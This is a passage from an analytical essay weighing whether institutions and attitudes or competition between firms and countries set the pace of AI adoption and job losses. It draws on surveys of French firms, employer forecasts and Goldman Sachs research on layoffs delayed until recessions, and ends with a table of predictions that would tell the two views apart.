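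The best evidence that attitudes may affect firms comes from France. Mouabbi and Stumpner (2026), in *An AI Adoption Gap Among French Firms?*, compared firms in twelve eurozone countries and found markedly lower adoption in France. Firm size and industry did not explain the gap. French firms cited a lack of AI skills less often than others did, and cited concerns about data, privacy and ethics more often. This fits a cultural explanation, though managers may also find it easier to mention privacy than to admit they have no use for the technology. The full note from the Banque de France (2026) reports a correlation of 0.55 between countries' past investment in AI and their plans, which suggests the differences may widen. Even so, Genre and Parpais found that two-thirds of French firms with at least 20 employees used generative AI at the start of 2026, mainly in support functions.

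### Competition and the possibility of a sudden change

Someone who thinks that competition overrides social choice can argue that in nearly all of this, rules and opinions only slightly changed a course that rivalry between companies and countries had already fixed. OpenAI shelved one model but released another within weeks. Moonshot gave up some hacking ability but still produced a model far better at hacking than its previous one. Shares fell, but companies kept building. President Trump said in early November that he did not mind guardrails on AI as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China.

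The slow effect on jobs may not last either. In Lichtenberg (2026), *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*, the Goldman Sachs economist Joseph Briggs finds that companies have historically delayed automation layoffs until recessions. If they do so again, many layoffs could come within a few months after several years of small effects. The law firm Littler surveyed nearly 500 executives, lawyers and personnel managers in Europe, and 28 per cent already linked job cuts at their organisations to AI that they used or expected to use, up from 13 per cent in 2025.

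Employers' expectations are weaker evidence. In McKinsey's latest survey, 39 per cent of respondents expect AI to reduce their workforce within a year. If they overestimate by as much as last year's respondents did, the share that actually do so will be about 17 per cent. Executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expect AI to cut employment at their firms by only 0.7 per cent over three years, while employees expect it to raise employment by 0.5 per cent.

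Neither reading is clearly better supported yet, partly because both predict much of what happened in 2025 and 2026, but their predictions for the next few years differ.

| What to watch | If institutions and habits set the pace | If competition soon overcomes them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Profits from AI as models improve | They rise mainly in firms that have reorganised | They rise in most firms, including those that have not |
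| New firms organised around AI | They grow slowly, because customers and regulators are cautious | They quickly take business from older firms |
| Countries that have the same models but different rules and attitudes | Large differences in use last for a decade or more | Use becomes similar within a few years |
| AI development after a long fall in investment | It slows considerably | Governments or richer rivals keep it going |

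If one new product suddenly succeeded with no change in rules or organisation, that would favour Altman's explanation that the earlier products were at fault.

A recession would test Briggs's theory soonest. American employers shed 6,000 jobs in November, when economists had expected them to add 90,000, though one weak month is not a recession. Firms also lay people off in recessions for reasons unrelated to AI, so total job losses would be weak evidence for or against the theory. A better test would compare firms that use AI with similar firms that do not. In the OECD's survey, the shares that had cut staff were almost equal, at 11 and 12 per cent. If the firms using AI cut far more staff in a recession and did not rehire afterwards, they had probably only been delaying the cuts.
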